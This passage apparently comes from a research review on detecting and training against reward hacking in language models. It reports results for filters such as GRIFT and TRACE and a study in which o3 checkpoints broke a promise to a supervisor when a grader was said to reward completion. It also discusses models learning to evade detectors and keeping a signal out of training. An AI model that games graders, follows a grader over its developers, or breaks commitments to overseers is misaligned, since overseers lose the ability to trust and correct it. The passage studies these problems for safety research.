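| TRACE filter | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| GRIFT filter | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| No loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |

GRIFT was the best filter on all three tasks. In maths, 88 percent of the responses it kept passed the test with the wrong hint, compared with 71 percent for TRACE. But stopping early accounted for most of the improvement in maths over continued training, raising accuracy from 5.7 to 30.5 percent on its own. The filter added 6.6 points, a little over a third of the gap between the early checkpoint and training without the loophole.

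The team also used the signal mildly, filtering only once with fingerprints from a checkpoint that had never trained against them. Over many rounds, the model might have produced more gaming that the filter missed. The experiment therefore supports filtering data once but does not show that a penalty would work.

### Policies that respond to what they think the grader wants

All these forms of suppression can happen even if the policy has no concept of a detector. A policy that has this concept could also adjust its behaviour to what it predicts the detector will reward or punish.

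Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded completing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, while the other swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies a task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

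| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The comparison between copies matters because the documents made honesty more prominent in general, and both early copies broke the promise less often than before. Tests of coding style gave similar results. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. This trend is an average over 14 coding tests, and it varied between them.

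A penalty on gaming might then teach such a model that the grader marks down gaming on tasks like these, without making it less inclined to follow the grader. Its behaviour and the signal would both improve during training, but gaming could return where the model expected no checks or a different grader. Højmark and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train the o3 checkpoints against a detector. Safety training, which these checkpoints lacked, might also change the result.

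Comparing two altered copies of a policy can reveal whether it follows its grader or its developers. Ordinary scores miss this difference because both kinds of policy act alike when the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) recommends auditing checkpoints this way during training as well as after release.

### Keeping a signal in reserve

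One precaution is to keep at least one signal out of training and use it only to check the result. This works best if the reserved signal is of a different kind from those used in training. A second language model with a similar prompt is a poor choice, because training against one judge can also reduce the accuracy of others. Wong and colleagues found that when a policy trained against one judge, that judge's accuracy on the first three runs fell by 43 percent, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 percent.

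Keeping a signal in reserve can also be expensive. In the alignment test example, only 18 percent of models pass, so a developer would need 5.6 training runs on average to get one that passes. The reply post *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* considers runs that cost $10 billion each, so the average total would be about $56 billion. Runs that use similar methods may also fail for the same reason, so several failures suggest that the next run will probably fail too.

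The reply also argues that training on a signal can be the better choice, even if it ruins the signal. The odds that a passing model is aligned are

[P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds of alignment before the test

If the developer keeps the test in reserve, the odds that a passing model is aligned are 9 × 1/9, or even. Suppose training on the test makes it uninformative, so that the first factor falls from 9 to 1, but raises the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 percent. A passing model is then aligned 60 percent of the time instead of 50. If training raises the share only to 30 percent, the developer would have done better to keep the test in reserve. Nobody can measure that share directly without knowing the objective, so the developer has to decide based on arguments about which changes training is likely to make.

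A signal kept out of the reward also becomes less reliable if developers keep adjusting the training until it stops firing, because each adjustment slightly favours models that do not trigger it. Repairing the loophole itself avoids much of this pressure. If the signal leads a reviewer to a leaked answer or a faulty test, the developer can remove it and train again, and exploiting that flaw no longer earns reward, whether or not the detector would have caught it. This takes longer than subtracting a penalty, and it works only for flaws that the reviewer recognises and can fix.
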